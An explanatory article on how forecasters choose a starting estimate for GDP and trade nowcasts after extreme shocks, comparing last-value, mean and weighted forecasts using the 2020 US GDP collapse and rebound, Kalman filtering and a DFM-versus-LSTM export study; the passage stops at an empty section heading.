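# Where to start a forecast when shocks are extreme: the last observation or the mean

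## Forecasting a quarter before its data arrive

Statistical offices publish gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces less what it uses up in producing it, weeks or months after the period it covers. Central banks and finance ministries cannot wait that long, so forecasters produce nowcasts, which are estimates for the current or just-ended period made before the official figure comes out. The first estimate for a new period is called the starting estimate. Forecasters making it have little or no data on the period itself, so they have to rely on the history of the series. They usually start at the last observed value, at the long-run average, or somewhere between them. The choice hardly matters in a calm economy, where the last value and the average are close together, but after a very large shock they can be tens of percentage points apart.

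On 30 July 2020, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) reported that GDP had fallen at an annual rate of 32.9% (about 9.5% at a quarterly rate) in the second quarter, the first full quarter of the COVID-19 pandemic. The release, *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2020 (Advance Estimate) and Annual Update* (2020), also put average growth over the preceding expansion, from mid-2009 to the end of 2019, at 2.3% a year. The official figure for July to September was three months away, so anyone who needed a forecast for that quarter before then had to decide how to use the 32.9% figure.

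### The last value, the mean and the points between

A last-value forecast sets the next value equal to the last observed one. In July 2020, it predicted that GDP would again shrink at an annual rate of 32.9%. That meant another fall of about 9.5% in three months, which would have left GDP some 18% below its first-quarter level. A mean forecast sets the next value equal to the long-run average, regardless of what happened in the last quarter. With BEA's 2.3% as the average, it predicted modest growth. The 2.3% covers only an expansion, and other periods give somewhat different averages, but a difference of a point or so is trivial beside the 35-point gap between the two forecasts.

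Between these two lies a weighted compromise:

forecast = mean + w × (last value − mean)

The weight w is the share of the gap between the last value and the mean that the forecaster keeps. A weight of 1 gives the last-value forecast and a weight of 0 gives the mean forecast. Using a weight below 1 is called shrinkage. In July 2020 the last value was −32.9% and the mean was 2.3%, a gap of −35.2 points. A forecaster who kept half of the gap would have started at 2.3 − 17.6 = −15.3%, and one who kept a quarter would have started at −6.5%. The best weight depends mainly on persistence, the correlation between one period's value and the next.

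GDP rose at an annual rate of 33.4% in the third quarter, by the estimate BEA published that December. All three forecasts missed badly: the last-value forecast by 66.3 points, the halfway forecast by 48.7 and the mean forecast by 31.1. The outcome was above the mean and the last value was below it, so moving the forecast from the mean towards the last value made it worse. The last-value forecast overshot in the sense that it extended a fall that had already reversed. Some evidence of the reversal was public at the time. BEA noted in its release for the second quarter that some areas had partially lifted their stay-at-home orders in May and June, before the quarter ended.

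### Two meanings of "conservative"

Forecasters use "conservative" for both ends of this scale. Some mean a forecast that stays near the long-run average and discounts whatever has just happened. Others mean one that assumes as little change as possible from the present, such as the last-value forecast. The Golden Rule of Forecasting, a well-known maxim, is to be conservative, and in July 2020 the two readings of that advice led to forecasts 35 points apart. From here on, a conservative start means a starting estimate close to the mean.

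"No change" is also ambiguous. It can mean that growth will stay the same or that the level of GDP will stay the same. The second assumption, the no-change-in-level forecast, implies zero growth. In July 2020 this was only 2.3 points from the mean forecast but 32.9 points from the last-value forecast for growth, which implied a second collapse in GDP.

### Late, partial and revised data

The forecaster in the July example had the last observation, but it is often not yet available. BEA publishes an "advance" estimate of each quarter's GDP about one month after the quarter ends, followed by "second" and "third" estimates at roughly monthly intervals. Until 30 July 2020, anyone forecasting the third quarter had no official figure for the second, and the latest published growth rate was the first quarter's −5.0%.

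Some nowcasts begin earlier still. *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) describes a model at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that follows more than thirty monthly and quarterly series. It is a dynamic factor model, which explains many series by a few unobserved common factors that evolve over time. For the first quarter of 2023, the bank started the nowcast in December 2022, shortly after BEA's second estimate for the third quarter of 2022. BEA had not yet published a GDP figure for the fourth quarter, so the newest figure was two quarters older than the one the model had to estimate. The bank then updated the estimate every Friday with the week's releases.

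Those releases arrive at different times. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, Second Quarter 2020 (Advance Estimate) and Annual Update* (2020), the technical note to the July release, describes how BEA dealt with the same problem in its advance estimate. For consumer spending on goods, motor vehicle sales, and exports and imports of goods, BEA had all three months of the quarter. For construction it had April and May and had to assume a figure for June, which for single-family homes it based on housing starts. It filled other gaps using credit card transactions, news reports on reopenings and trade association figures such as the number of patient visits. In a table of such data with a column for each series and a row for each month, some columns run to the latest month and others stop a row or two earlier. Economists call this uneven bottom of the table the ragged edge. Nowcasting models have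 to work with incomplete rows, because cutting the table off at the last complete row would discard the newest observations, which a nowcaster needs most.

The figures also change after publication. A data vintage is the data as they stood on a given date, before later releases and revisions. In the July vintage, second-quarter growth in 2020 was −32.9%; by the third estimate in September, BEA (2020) had revised it to −31.4%. That revision was larger than usual but not extreme. BEA's *2024 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2024) gives the average change between the advance and third estimates, ignoring sign, as 0.6 percentage points for 1996 to 2022. Revisions continue after the third estimate, with an update every September and a more thorough one about every five years. Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf (2024), in *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income,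 and Their Major Components*, compared advance estimates for 1999 to 2022 with the latest ones available and found an average gap of 1.21 points. That is enough to turn a small contraction into growth, as the 2024 update did when it changed the second quarter of 2022 from −0.6% to 0.3%.

A fair test of which starting point works better gives each method only the data vintage available on the day of the forecast, because today's revised series include corrections that nobody had at the time. Almuzara and colleagues used the vintages available week by week to reconstruct what their model would have produced in each quarter since 2006. The model itself still reflects hindsight, since its techniques are more recent than many of the quarters in the test, so the researchers call the results "historical reconstructions".

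### Annual rates and the official figures

BEA publishes quarterly GDP growth at an annual rate, the growth that would result if the quarter's pace continued for four quarters. The formula compounds the quarterly change:

annual rate = ((this quarter's level ÷ last quarter's level)⁴ − 1) × 100

The quarterly growth factor is the fourth root of the annualized one. A fall of 31.4% at an annual rate gives a factor of 0.686, whose fourth root is about 0.910, so GDP fell by 9.0% in the quarter. For ordinary growth, multiplying the quarterly rate by four is close enough to the annual rate. In a BEA example from late 2003, a quarterly rise of 1.0% becomes 4.0% a year. This shortcut is inaccurate for extreme quarters because compounding makes the annualized rate smaller than four times the quarterly rate for large falls and larger for large rises.

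Almuzara and colleagues list the advance and third estimates for the pandemic quarters. The last column below gives the third estimates converted to quarterly rates.

| Quarter | Advance estimate (annual rate, %) | Third estimate (annual rate, %) | Third estimate (quarterly rate, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020:Q1 | −4.8 | −5.0 | −1.3 |
| 2020:Q2 | −32.9 | −31.4 | −9.0 |
| 2020:Q3 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 7.5 |
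| 2020:Q4 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| 2021:Q1 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 1.6 |

These are the figures forecasters were trying to predict and reacting to at the time. BEA has since revised them, most recently in September 2025, when it revised GDP from the first quarter of 2020 onwards (BEA, 2025).

The rise of 33.4% did not undo the fall of 31.4%, because it started from a smaller base. *Third Quarter GDP Will Paint Misleading Picture of Recovery* (2020), a brief from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, argued that record growth would make the recovery look stronger than it was. The brief came out the day before BEA released the third-quarter figure, and days before a presidential election. It had a political purpose, but its arithmetic is right. GDP needed to grow at an annual rate of 45.8% to undo the second-quarter fall alone, and at 53.4% to return to its pre-pandemic level. It remained 3.4% below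 its level at the end of 2019, according to BEA's *Gross Domestic Product (Third Estimate), Corporate Profits (Revised), and GDP by Industry* (2020).

Annual rates also magnify forecast errors. The last-value forecast missed by 66 points at an annual rate, which is about 17 points at a quarterly rate (a forecast of −9.5% against an outcome of 7.5%). That is still an enormous error for GDP, but it is much smaller than the two-thirds of the economy that the annual figure might suggest.

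### Measuring the misses

Two measures of accuracy are standard. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the misses, ignoring whether the forecast was too high or too low. The root mean square error (RMSE) squares each miss, averages the squares and takes the square root of the result:

MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) ÷ n

RMSE = √((e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) ÷ n)

Here e₁ to eₙ are the individual misses and n is their number. Both measures are in the same units as the forecast, here percentage points, but the RMSE gives more weight to big misses. A forecaster who is wrong by 5 points four times running has an MAE and an RMSE of 5. One who is exactly right three times and then wrong by 20 also has an MAE of 5, but an RMSE of 10, because squaring makes one miss of 20 count as much as sixteen misses of 5. The extra weight makes sense when one disastrous error would do the forecast's user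 more harm than several moderate ones.

Suppose that over the five pandemic quarters one forecaster always repeats the previous quarter's advance estimate, beginning with the 2.1% growth that BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 1st Quarter 2020 (Third Estimate)* (2020) gives for the end of 2019, and another always forecasts the mean, 2.3%. Measured against the third estimates, the last-value forecasts miss by 7.1, 26.6, 66.3, 28.8 and 2.4 points, and the mean forecasts by 7.3, 33.7, 31.1, 2.0 and 4.1. The last-value forecasts are closer in three of the five quarters, including the contraction, but their average errors are larger, with an MAE of 26.2 against 15.6 and an RMSE of 34.6 against 20.9. Both averages favour the mean because of the rebound in the third quarter of 2020 and the quarter after it. The third quarter alone makes up about half of the last-value forecaster's total absolute error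 and nearly three-quarters of the total squared error.

Almuzara and colleagues report the mean squared error, the square of the RMSE, and leave the second and third quarters of 2020 out of their overall average. Their reconstructed final nowcasts for the 55 quarters from 2006 to 2019 have a mean squared error of 1.3 against BEA's advance estimates, so the squared errors total roughly 72. A single 31-point miss has a squared error of over 960, so the two extreme quarters would dominate the average if they were included. Without them, the average describes how the model does in ordinary conditions, where the starting point matters least. The choice of vintage also matters in these calmer quarters. The same nowcasts have a mean squared error of 2.1 against BEA's third estimates.

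## How much weight the last observation deserves

The mean forecast had the smaller average error over the five pandemic quarters, but five quarters are too few to choose a weight from, especially when one of them accounts for so much of the result. In theory, the best weight for a series that fluctuates around a stable average depends on the persistence ρ, not on the size of the shocks. This result changes if some shocks last longer than others, or if the forecaster looks at the level of GDP instead of its growth.

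### The error formula

Suppose that growth follows a first-order autoregression, a model in which each value keeps a fixed share of the previous value's distance from the mean and adds a new shock:

next value = μ + ρ × (last value − μ) + shock

Here μ is the mean, ρ is the persistence, and the shock is unpredictable and averages zero. The series is stationary, which means that its mean, its variance σ² and its correlations stay the same over time. A forecaster who puts weight w on the last observation makes this error:

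error = (next value − μ) − w × (last value − μ)

The mean squared error is the average of its square. The square of the first term averages σ² and the square of the second averages w²σ². The product of the two distances from the mean averages ρσ², because ρ is their correlation, and it enters the square as −2w times that amount. Adding the pieces gives:

mean squared error = σ² × (1 − 2wρ + w²) = σ² × [(1 − ρ²) + (w − ρ)²]

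The term 1 − ρ² comes from the new shock, and no choice of w can reduce it. The term (w − ρ)² is the error added by a wrong weight. It is zero when w = ρ, so the best weight equals the persistence. The last-value forecast (w = 1) has an error of 2(1 − ρ)σ² and the mean forecast (w = 0) one of σ², so the last value beats the mean only if ρ exceeds 0.5.

The table gives the mean squared error of each forecast as a multiple of σ².

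| Persistence ρ | Last-value forecast | Mean forecast | Best weight (w = ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.36 |

At ρ = 0.3, the last-value forecast's error is 40% larger than the mean forecast's, while the best weight improves on the mean by only 9%. Any weight between 0 and 0.6 also beats the mean, so a forecaster can gain from shrinkage without knowing ρ exactly. If ρ is negative, values above the mean tend to precede values below it, so the best forecast lies on the opposite side of the mean from the last observation.

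The derivation uses only the correlation between neighbouring values, so it holds for any stationary series. When a series is more complicated than a first-order autoregression, older observations can improve the forecast further.

Weather forecasters have had these results since around 1960. They call the last-value forecast "persistence" and the mean forecast "climatology". Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, pointed out that meteorologists had long known when each is more accurate and that a weighted combination beats both, yet had made little use of either finding. Murphy wanted them to judge forecasts against the combination, which would lower the apparent skill of many operational forecasts. The same caution applies to nowcasts, because when the persistence parameter is 0.3, a model can comfortably beat the last-value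 forecast and still be worse than the mean. *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting* (2022) also treats the combination as a suitable reference, since it is easy to set up and needs no training.

For US output growth, ρ seems to be below the 0.5 threshold. Campbell and Mankiw (1987), in *Are Output Fluctuations Transitory?*, fitted 16 time-series models to the quarterly growth of gross national product (GNP, a measure close to GDP) from 1947 to 1985. In most of them, a 1% surprise in output eventually moves the forecast level of output by between 1.3% and 1.9%. In a first-order autoregression for growth, a surprise of 1 adds up over time to 1 + ρ + ρ² + …, or 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), so those totals correspond to a ρ between 0.23 and 0.47. The conversion is rough because most of the models were more complicated, but it suggests that in ordinary times the mean is a better forecast of US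 growth than the last quarter's figure, and that giving that figure a modest positive weight is better than either.

### Longer horizons and larger shocks

The weight on the last observation should fall as the forecast reaches further ahead. In a first-order autoregression, the best weight for a forecast h periods ahead is ρ to the power h, which is the correlation between values h periods apart. With ρ = 0.8, the weights for one to four periods ahead are 0.80, 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41, so the last value is a better forecast than the mean only for the first three periods. With ρ = 0.3, they are 0.30, 0.09, 0.03 and 0.01. When the New York Fed began its nowcast for early 2023, the newest GDP figure was two quarters older than the one it had to estimate, so with ρ = 0.3 the best weight on that figure was 0.09.

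*Intra-day solar irradiation forecast using RLS filters and satellite images* (2020) finds the same pattern in sunlight forecasts within a single day: the last value is better at short horizons and the historical average at long ones. At very long horizons, the last observation and the outcome are uncorrelated. The error of the last-value forecast then has variance 2σ², the sum of their variances, so its RMSE is √2 (about 1.41) times that of the mean forecast. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024), a paper on weather prediction, gives the same ratio as the upper limit for last-value errors.

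Larger shocks alone do not change the best weight. The variance σ² multiplies the whole formula, so it scales every forecast's error equally and does not change their ranking. With ρ = 0.3 and a standard deviation of 2 points, the RMSE is 2.4 points for the last value, 2.0 for the mean and 1.9 for the best weight. If the standard deviation is 20 points instead, the RMSEs are 23.7, 20.0 and 19.1, and the best weight is still 0.3. This result therefore does not support moving a forecast towards the mean only because shocks have become bigger.

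A wrong weight adds more error to the forecast when shocks are large. In July 2020 the last value was 35.2 points from the mean, so every 0.1 of weight moved the forecast by 3.5 points. In a quarter when the last value was 2 points from the mean, the same 0.1 would have moved it by 0.2. Forecasters can therefore be careless about the weight for years with little loss of accuracy, then make a large error in one quarter.

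### Temporary and lasting shocks

The best weight does change if the mix of temporary and lasting movements changes. Suppose a published figure is the sum of an underlying value, which carries over at least partly into later periods, and temporary noise, such as a strike, a storm or a sampling error. Before the figure arrives, the forecaster has a prior estimate of the underlying value, and the variance of the truth around that estimate is P. The variance of the noise is R. The forecaster then moves the estimate by a fraction K of the surprise:

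new estimate = prior estimate + K × (reading − prior estimate)

The error of the new estimate has a variance of (1 − K)²P + K²R. The first part is the lasting movement that the forecaster failed to follow, and the second is the noise that the forecaster mistook for movement. A larger K reduces one and increases the other. Their sum is smallest at:

K = P ÷ (P + R)

This fraction is the gain. The next table applies it to a reading 30 points below the mean, with the mean as the prior estimate.

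| Series | P | R | Gain | Change in the estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | −24.0 |
| Large temporary shocks | 4 | 100 | 0.04 | −1.2 |
| Large lasting shocks | 100 | 1 | 0.99 | −29.7 |

The two volatile series look almost the same. Their readings have variances of 104 and 101, and a reading 30 points below the mean is about three standard deviations out in both. But that reading should get almost no weight if the volatility comes from temporary shocks and nearly full weight if it comes from lasting ones. Knowing that the data have become volatile is therefore not enough to choose a weight, and the forecaster also needs a view on how long the shocks will last.

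The gain K is the weight for estimating the current underlying value, but a forecast needs the value one period ahead. If the underlying value keeps a share φ of its distance from the mean each period, and P is its long-run variance, the best weight on the last observation is φ × K. With φ = 0.9, the three weights are 0.72, 0.03 and 0.89. Each weight is also the correlation between neighbouring readings in that series, so the gain and the error formula give the same weight. Temporary noise lowers the measured persistence of a series, even when its underlying value changes slowly.

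### Extreme readings and heavy tails

The Kalman filter, the standard algorithm for tracking an unobserved value through noisy readings, applies the gain at every reading. The remaining uncertainty about the underlying value is then PR ÷ (P + R), and the filter adds Q, the variance of new lasting shocks, to get P for the next period. If Q and R stay fixed, P and the gain settle at constant values, such as P = 5 and a gain of 0.2 when Q = 1 and R = 20. Each estimate is then 0.2 times the newest reading, plus 0.16 times the one before, plus 0.128 times the one before that and so on, which forecasters call exponential smoothing.

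The calculation of the gain doesn't use the readings, so a forecaster who has fixed the variances could work out every future gain before seeing any data. The filter therefore responds in proportion to any surprise. With a gain of 0.2, a surprise of 1 point moves the estimate by 0.2 points, and a surprise of 30 points moves it by 6.

If the lasting shocks and the noise are both normally distributed, this is the best possible response, because the most likely explanation of any surprise divides it between movement and noise in the same ratio. In the quiet series that ratio is 80 to 20, whether the surprise is 1 point or 30. But a 30-point surprise in that series is more than 13 standard deviations, which is practically impossible under a normal distribution. If one happens anyway, the forecaster should doubt the assumed variances before trusting a gain that depends on them.

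Extreme readings occurred in 2020. Stock and Watson (2025), in *Recovering from COVID*, measured 128 monthly US series in units of their pre-pandemic standard deviations and tracked their spread month by month. The 5th percentile across the series fell as low as −3.6 standard deviations during the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and −62.7 in the COVID-19 recession.

Heavy-tailed distributions allow for such events because they produce extreme values rarely, but far more often than the normal curve does. If one reading in fifty in the quiet series carries noise with a variance of 400 instead of 1, a surprise of 2 points still moves the best estimate by 1.6 points, and a surprise of 6 points moves it by about 4.5. A surprise of 8 points moves it by only 2.9, because the reading is then more likely than not to be one of the noisy ones, and a surprise of 10 points moves it by only 0.3. At this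 size, a larger surprise is stronger evidence of a bad reading, so the forecaster does best to discount it.

A common choice of heavy-tailed distribution is Student's t, which resembles the bell curve but has thicker tails. Aravkin (2013), in *Robust and Trend-Following Student's t-Kalman Smoothers*, used it for the noise in the readings. Again, beyond a certain point, the more extreme a reading is, the less it moves the estimate. Student's t also makes the computation harder, so the filter in *Robust Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing Using Student's t Distribution* (2017) relies on approximations that the ordinary Kalman filter does not need.

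Heavy tails can also justify following an extreme observation closely, if they are in the lasting shocks. Suppose the noise is well behaved and one lasting shock in fifty has a variance of 400. A reading 30 points below the mean should then move the estimate by 29.9 points, since only a huge lasting shock could explain it. An earlier paper, *Robust and Trend-following Kalman Smoothers using Student's t* (2010), presents a method for each kind of heavy tail. One models the measurement noise as heavy-tailed and resists outliers, while the other models the lasting shocks as heavy-tailed and follows sudden changes.

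If extreme noise and extreme lasting shocks are both possible and equally rare, forecasters cannot tell them apart from a single reading. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error then moves about 15 points, halfway to the reading, although the true value is almost certainly close to 0 or close to 30. Forecasters can find out which only from later readings or from knowing what caused the shock. They were in this position when the second-quarter GDP figure came out in July 2020.

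### Holding growth constant or the level constant

All the calculations so far treat growth as the series that moves around a mean. But a temporary shock to the level of GDP makes growth fall when the shock arrives and rise when it passes.

With GDP in the last quarter of 2019 set to 100, BEA's third estimates put GDP at about 98.7, 89.9, 96.6 and 97.6 in the four quarters of 2020. The last figure matches the 2.4% fall over the year in BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, (Third Estimate), GDP by Industry, and Corporate Profits* (2021). A forecaster who had the second-quarter figure and needed to predict the third could hold any of several things constant, as the table shows.

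| Assumption for 2020:Q3 | GDP (2019:Q4 = 100) | Growth (annual rate, %) | Miss in the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last growth rate repeats | 81.8 | −31.4 | 14.8 too low |
| Level stays the same | 89.9 | 0.0 | 6.7 too low |
| Growth of 2% | 90.3 | 2.0 | 6.3 too low |
| Return to a 2% trend | 101.5 | 62.8 | 4.9 too high |
| Outcome | 96.6 | 33.4 | |

The last-value forecast for growth and the no-change-in-level forecast end up eight index points apart. The boldest-sounding assumption, a complete return to trend within three months, came closest, though only by a small margin.

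The growth errors over the rest of the year show how quickly the better starting point changed. They all use third estimates and a mean of 2%, so they differ slightly from the comparison above, which uses advance estimates.

| Quarter | Outcome (annual rate, %) | Last-value miss (points) | Constant 2% miss (points) | Weight that gives the outcome exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020:Q2 | −31.4 | 26.4 | 33.4 | 4.8 |
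| 2020:Q3 | 33.4 | 64.8 | 31.4 | −0.94 |
| 2020:Q4 | 4.3 | 29.1 | 2.3 | 0.07 |

The last column shows the weight that would have made each forecast exact, which can be calculated only with hindsight. In the second quarter even the last-value forecast understated the fall, because the small fall in the first quarter was the start of a much larger one. For the third quarter the best weight was negative. The last value was 33.4 points from the mean, and the forecast needed to be almost as far from the mean on the opposite side. In the fourth quarter the mean was nearly right.

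Growth rebounds in this way when a level recovers. Suppose GDP fluctuates around a rising trend, and a share φ of any gap from the trend carries over to the next quarter. If GDP drops from the trend to 10% below it and φ is 0.5, the best forecast for the next quarter is 5% below. The level forecast therefore puts a positive weight of 0.5 on the last observation. But the forecast for growth is a rise of about 5% after a fall of about 10%, so the weight on the last growth rate is about −0.5. Averaged over all quarters, the correlation between one quarter's growth and the next is −(1 − φ) ÷ 2, or −0.25 here. This is weaker than −0.5 because many falls reverse an earlier rise.

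US GDP was 11.1 index points below a 2% trend in the second quarter of 2020 and 4.9 points below it in the third, so 44% of the gap remained. A forecaster who had assumed that half would remain would have predicted a level of 95.9 and growth of about 30%, missing actual growth by less than 4 percentage points. The same assumption would have been badly wrong for the fourth quarter. It implied growth of about 13%, but GDP grew at 4.3% and closed only about a tenth of the remaining gap.

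Quarterly averages hid part of the rebound. According to Stock and Watson, consumer spending after inflation fell by 6.6% in March 2020 and another 11% in April, then rose by 14% over the next two months. If February is 100, spending was about 83 in April and 95 in June. If May was halfway between them, June was 6.5% above the second-quarter average. Had spending stayed at its June level through the third quarter, the official figures would still have shown quarterly growth of 6.5%, or about 29% at an annual rate. A forecast that held spending constant was therefore much better if it started from June rather than from the second-quarter average. These are revised figures, and a forecaster at the time would have had rougher ones.

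### Whether recessions leave lasting losses

A negative weight on growth makes sense only if output recovers what it lost, and economists have argued for decades over whether it does. The conventional view in the 1980s was that recessions are temporary departures from a trend. Campbell and Mankiw tested this view by estimating how much a surprise in output today should change a forecast for five or ten years ahead. If recessions are temporary, the forecast should barely change. They estimated that it should change by 1.3 to 1.9 times the size of the surprise. This implies that after an unexpected fall, output drops further below its earlier path and does not return to it, so the weight on last quarter's growth should be positive.

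They avoided a common error that favours the conventional view that output returns to its trend. Many economists first fit a straight trend line to output and then study the deviations from it. This forces the deviations to return to zero, even in a series with no tendency to return to anything. In simulations of 100 quarterly observations from a series in which every shock is permanent, the median estimate is that 91% of a deviation survives each quarter. At that rate, only 2% of a shock would remain after ten years, when in fact all of it does.

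Some of Campbell and Mankiw's own results show less persistence than their headline number. In three of their 16 models the effect of a surprise dies out slowly, with 40% to 60% of it left after five years. Annual data back to 1869 show much less persistence. Before 1929 the correlation between one year's growth and the next was slightly negative, at about −0.17 in the simplest model, but Campbell and Mankiw distrusted GNP figures that old. Their models are also linear, so they treat rises and falls alike and assume that a 9% fall has ten times the effect of a 0.9% fall. Because the estimates average over mostly small surprises, they may be a poor guide to a collapse.

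Milton Friedman's "plucking model" does not assume that symmetry. Friedman compared output to an elastic string glued lightly to the underside of a rigid horizontal board, which represents the most the economy can produce. Recessions pluck the string downwards by varying amounts, and afterwards it returns to the board. The size of a recession should then predict the size of the recovery, but the size of an expansion should not help predict the next recession. Friedman first proposed the idea in the 1960s and concluded in *The "Plucking Model" of Business Fluctuations Revisited* (1993) that the next quarter-century of data supported it.

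*A Plucking Model of Business Cycles* (Dupraz, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2019) tests both predictions on US unemployment from 1948 to 2018. For each additional percentage point that unemployment rose in a contraction, it fell by 1.09 points more in the following expansion. The size of an expansion had no statistically reliable link to the size of the next contraction. These results rest on only ten contractions. They also concern unemployment, which has no upward trend and can return to 5% while output stays below its old path, for example if productivity grows more slowly or people leave the workforce.

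Tests on US output itself support the same conclusion. *Friedman's Plucking Model of Business Fluctuations* (Kim and Nelson, 1999) uses a model that allows for both plucks and symmetric fluctuations around a changing trend, and finds that plucks describe US GDP well. *Nonlinearity and the Permanent Effects of Recessions* (Kim, Morley and Piger, 2005) adds a "bounce-back" term to a model that switches between recession and expansion, so that growth can be unusually fast just after a recession. It estimates a large bounce-back and small permanent losses in US GDP, but larger permanent losses in other countries.

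Broader international evidence gives less reason to expect a recovery. *Recovery from economic disasters* studied 180 severe contractions in 38 countries over two centuries and another 204 in 182 countries since the Second World War. Its statistical tests, which focus on the worst outcomes, suggest that output does not return to its earlier trend in the short run after large falls and that the losses are likely to be permanent. *Hysteresis and Business Cycles*, a review of research on lasting damage from recessions, makes a similar case using the global financial crisis, which left output in advanced economies far below its earlier trends.

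The pandemic provided evidence for both starting points. Stock and Watson find that it was the first US business cycle since 1960 in which GDP returned to its pre-recession trend. Euro area GDP did not. Stock and Watson attribute the US economy's unusual behaviour mostly to a single shock that followed the waves of COVID-19 deaths and had largely disappeared by late 2022, while normal dynamics continued underneath. In terms of the gain, the shock was huge and mostly temporary. But that conclusion relies on several years of later data. A forecaster in July 2020 who looked only at the previous 60 years would have found no US recession after which GDP had returned to its old trend.

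The plucking results are compatible with that record. Stock and Watson note that US trend growth has slowed over the decades, so GDP can recover most of what it lost in a recession and still end up below a trend line drawn through the previous expansion.

For a starting estimate, the speed of the recovery matters more than its final extent, and past recessions were a poor guide to that speed in 2020. In the data of Dupraz and colleagues, unemployment typically rises by 1.9 points a year in contractions and falls by only 0.9 points a year in expansions. After April 2020 it fell from 14.8% to 6.9% in six months. A forecaster who fully believed the plucking model would have expected a recovery in proportion to the collapse, but spread over years, and would have found no reason in past recessions to expect most of it in the third quarter. The reason to expect a faster recovery was that governments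 had closed businesses that could reopen, and some of those businesses had begun to reopen in May.

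## World exports in 2020 and 2021: a reactive model against a cautious one

World exports collapsed and rebounded at almost the same time as US GDP. The value of world goods exports fell by 16.5% in the second quarter of 2020 and rose by 21.6% in the third. These and all later export figures are quarterly rates; at an annual rate, the fall would be about 51%. Hopp (2021), in *Performance of LSTM Neural Networks in Nowcasting during the COVID-19 Crisis*, used the episode to compare two nowcasting models at the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD). One was a dynamic factor model (DFM), which carries much of the last quarter's movement into the next. The other was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads data in time order. Hopp's version starts near the average and moves more slowly than the DFM.

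Hopp argued that in volatile conditions early estimates should ideally be conservative, to leave room for uncertainty, and should move towards a final figure as more data come in. The LSTM had the lower average error in 10 of 15 comparisons, but its estimates were slower to reflect the contraction. The two models also differ in many ways besides their starting points, so the study is weaker evidence for a conservative start than that count suggests.

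### How the factor model starts a new quarter

Official figures for world trade appear about four months after the quarter they cover, as Cantú (2020) noted in *Nowcasting global trade in goods and services*, a presentation of UNCTAD's DFM. Until then the model infers export growth from indicators such as factory orders, industrial production and container traffic. It has two equations, shown here in simplified form with a single factor:

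growth of a series = its average + its loading × factor + its own noise

factor now = φ × factor one period ago + shock

The loading measures how strongly a series moves with the factor, and φ is the share of the factor that carries over from one period to the next. World exports, the target, are one of the series in the first equation, so their past values help estimate the factor. Cantú called this "a joint model of the target variable and all indicators".

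The Kalman filter then works through the data in two steps. In the predict step it multiplies the last estimate of the factor by φ. In the update step it compares each new figure with the value that the predicted factor implies and applies the gain to the difference. It can skip any series that has no new figure. Before any data for a new quarter arrive, every series is missing and only the predict step is left, which gives:

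starting estimate = average + loading × φ × last estimated factor

Suppose exports grow by 1% in an average quarter, the last estimate of the factor puts them 20 points below that average, and φ is 0.6 per quarter. The model then starts its forecast for the next quarter at 1 − 0.6 × 20 = −11%. The forecast differs from the last value because φ is below 1 and the filter attributes part of any surprise to noise. But φ is estimated from data before 2020, so the model gives a pandemic quarter the same weight as an ordinary one.

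The publication lag makes this worse. If the official figure for the last quarter is not out yet, the model starts from its own estimate of that quarter, so any error in the estimate carries into the next forecast. Hopp observed that the DFM's forecasts for one quarter appeared to "flow into" those for the next.

### How the network starts one

An LSTM goes through a window of past months in order and keeps a running memory, which it updates at each month:

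new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new content

The gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the month's data and its own previous output. A forget gate near 1 preserves the old memory, and an input gate near 0 keeps the new month out of it. An output gate controls how much of the memory the network passes on. After the last month, the network turns the result into a forecast. Hopp (2021) explained in an earlier paper in the same series, *Economic Nowcasting with Long Short-Term Memory Artificial Neural Networks (LSTM)*, that this design lets the network use older information that simpler recurrent networks tend to lose.

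Hopp's LSTM starts near the average partly because the target's own past is not among its inputs. According to the documentation of *nowcast_lstm*, the software library Hopp wrote for these models, forecasts depend only on past values of the independent variables, by default over the previous 12 months. The treatment of missing data has the same effect, because Hopp filled each missing figure at the end of a series with that series' mean, which amounts to a mean forecast for every input. If retail sales grow by 0.3% in an average month but fell by 20% in the last published month, the missing months after it are still filled with 0.3%. At the start of a quarter, the latest months in the window therefore contain mostly average values, and the network produces a forecast fairly close to the average.

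The forecast is not exactly the mean, because the older months in the window still contain the shock. Recent exports also affect the forecast indirectly, since the inputs include monthly exports from several countries, and the models for export volumes and for services both use past values of world goods exports.

### The design of the test

Hopp forecast the value of world goods exports, their volume (which leaves out price changes) and the value of world services exports. Each goods model used 17 series and the services model used 21, all from a pool of 45 that included the three targets. The DFM and the LSTM used the same selection. Hopp trained both on the 59 quarters from 2005:Q2 to 2019:Q4 and left them unchanged afterwards. Networks trained on identical data give different forecasts because their initial weights are random, so Hopp averaged the forecasts of ten.

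Hopp ran both models on real data vintages, which are copies of the data as they stood at the time. UNCTAD had saved these monthly from March to July 2020 and weekly from August 2020 to October 2021. For each quarter from 2020:Q2 to 2021:Q2, Hopp used the vintages from 100 days before to 100 days after a target date, the first day of the quarter's last month. For 2020:Q3 that date was 1 September, so the forecasts ran from late May, more than a month before the quarter began, to early December.

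Hopp's earlier paper compared the same two kinds of model over 2016:Q4 to 2019:Q4, using simulated vintages and 100 random selections of inputs for each target. With the data available in the first month of a quarter, the models were practically equal. The mean absolute error for goods export values was 1.49 percentage points for the LSTM and 1.50 for the DFM. For volumes it was 0.60 against 0.64, and for services 1.23 against 1.29. A simple autoregressive benchmark beat both on services, with an error of 1.19. The LSTM's lead over the DFM grew as more data arrived.

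### Goods export values, quarter by quarter

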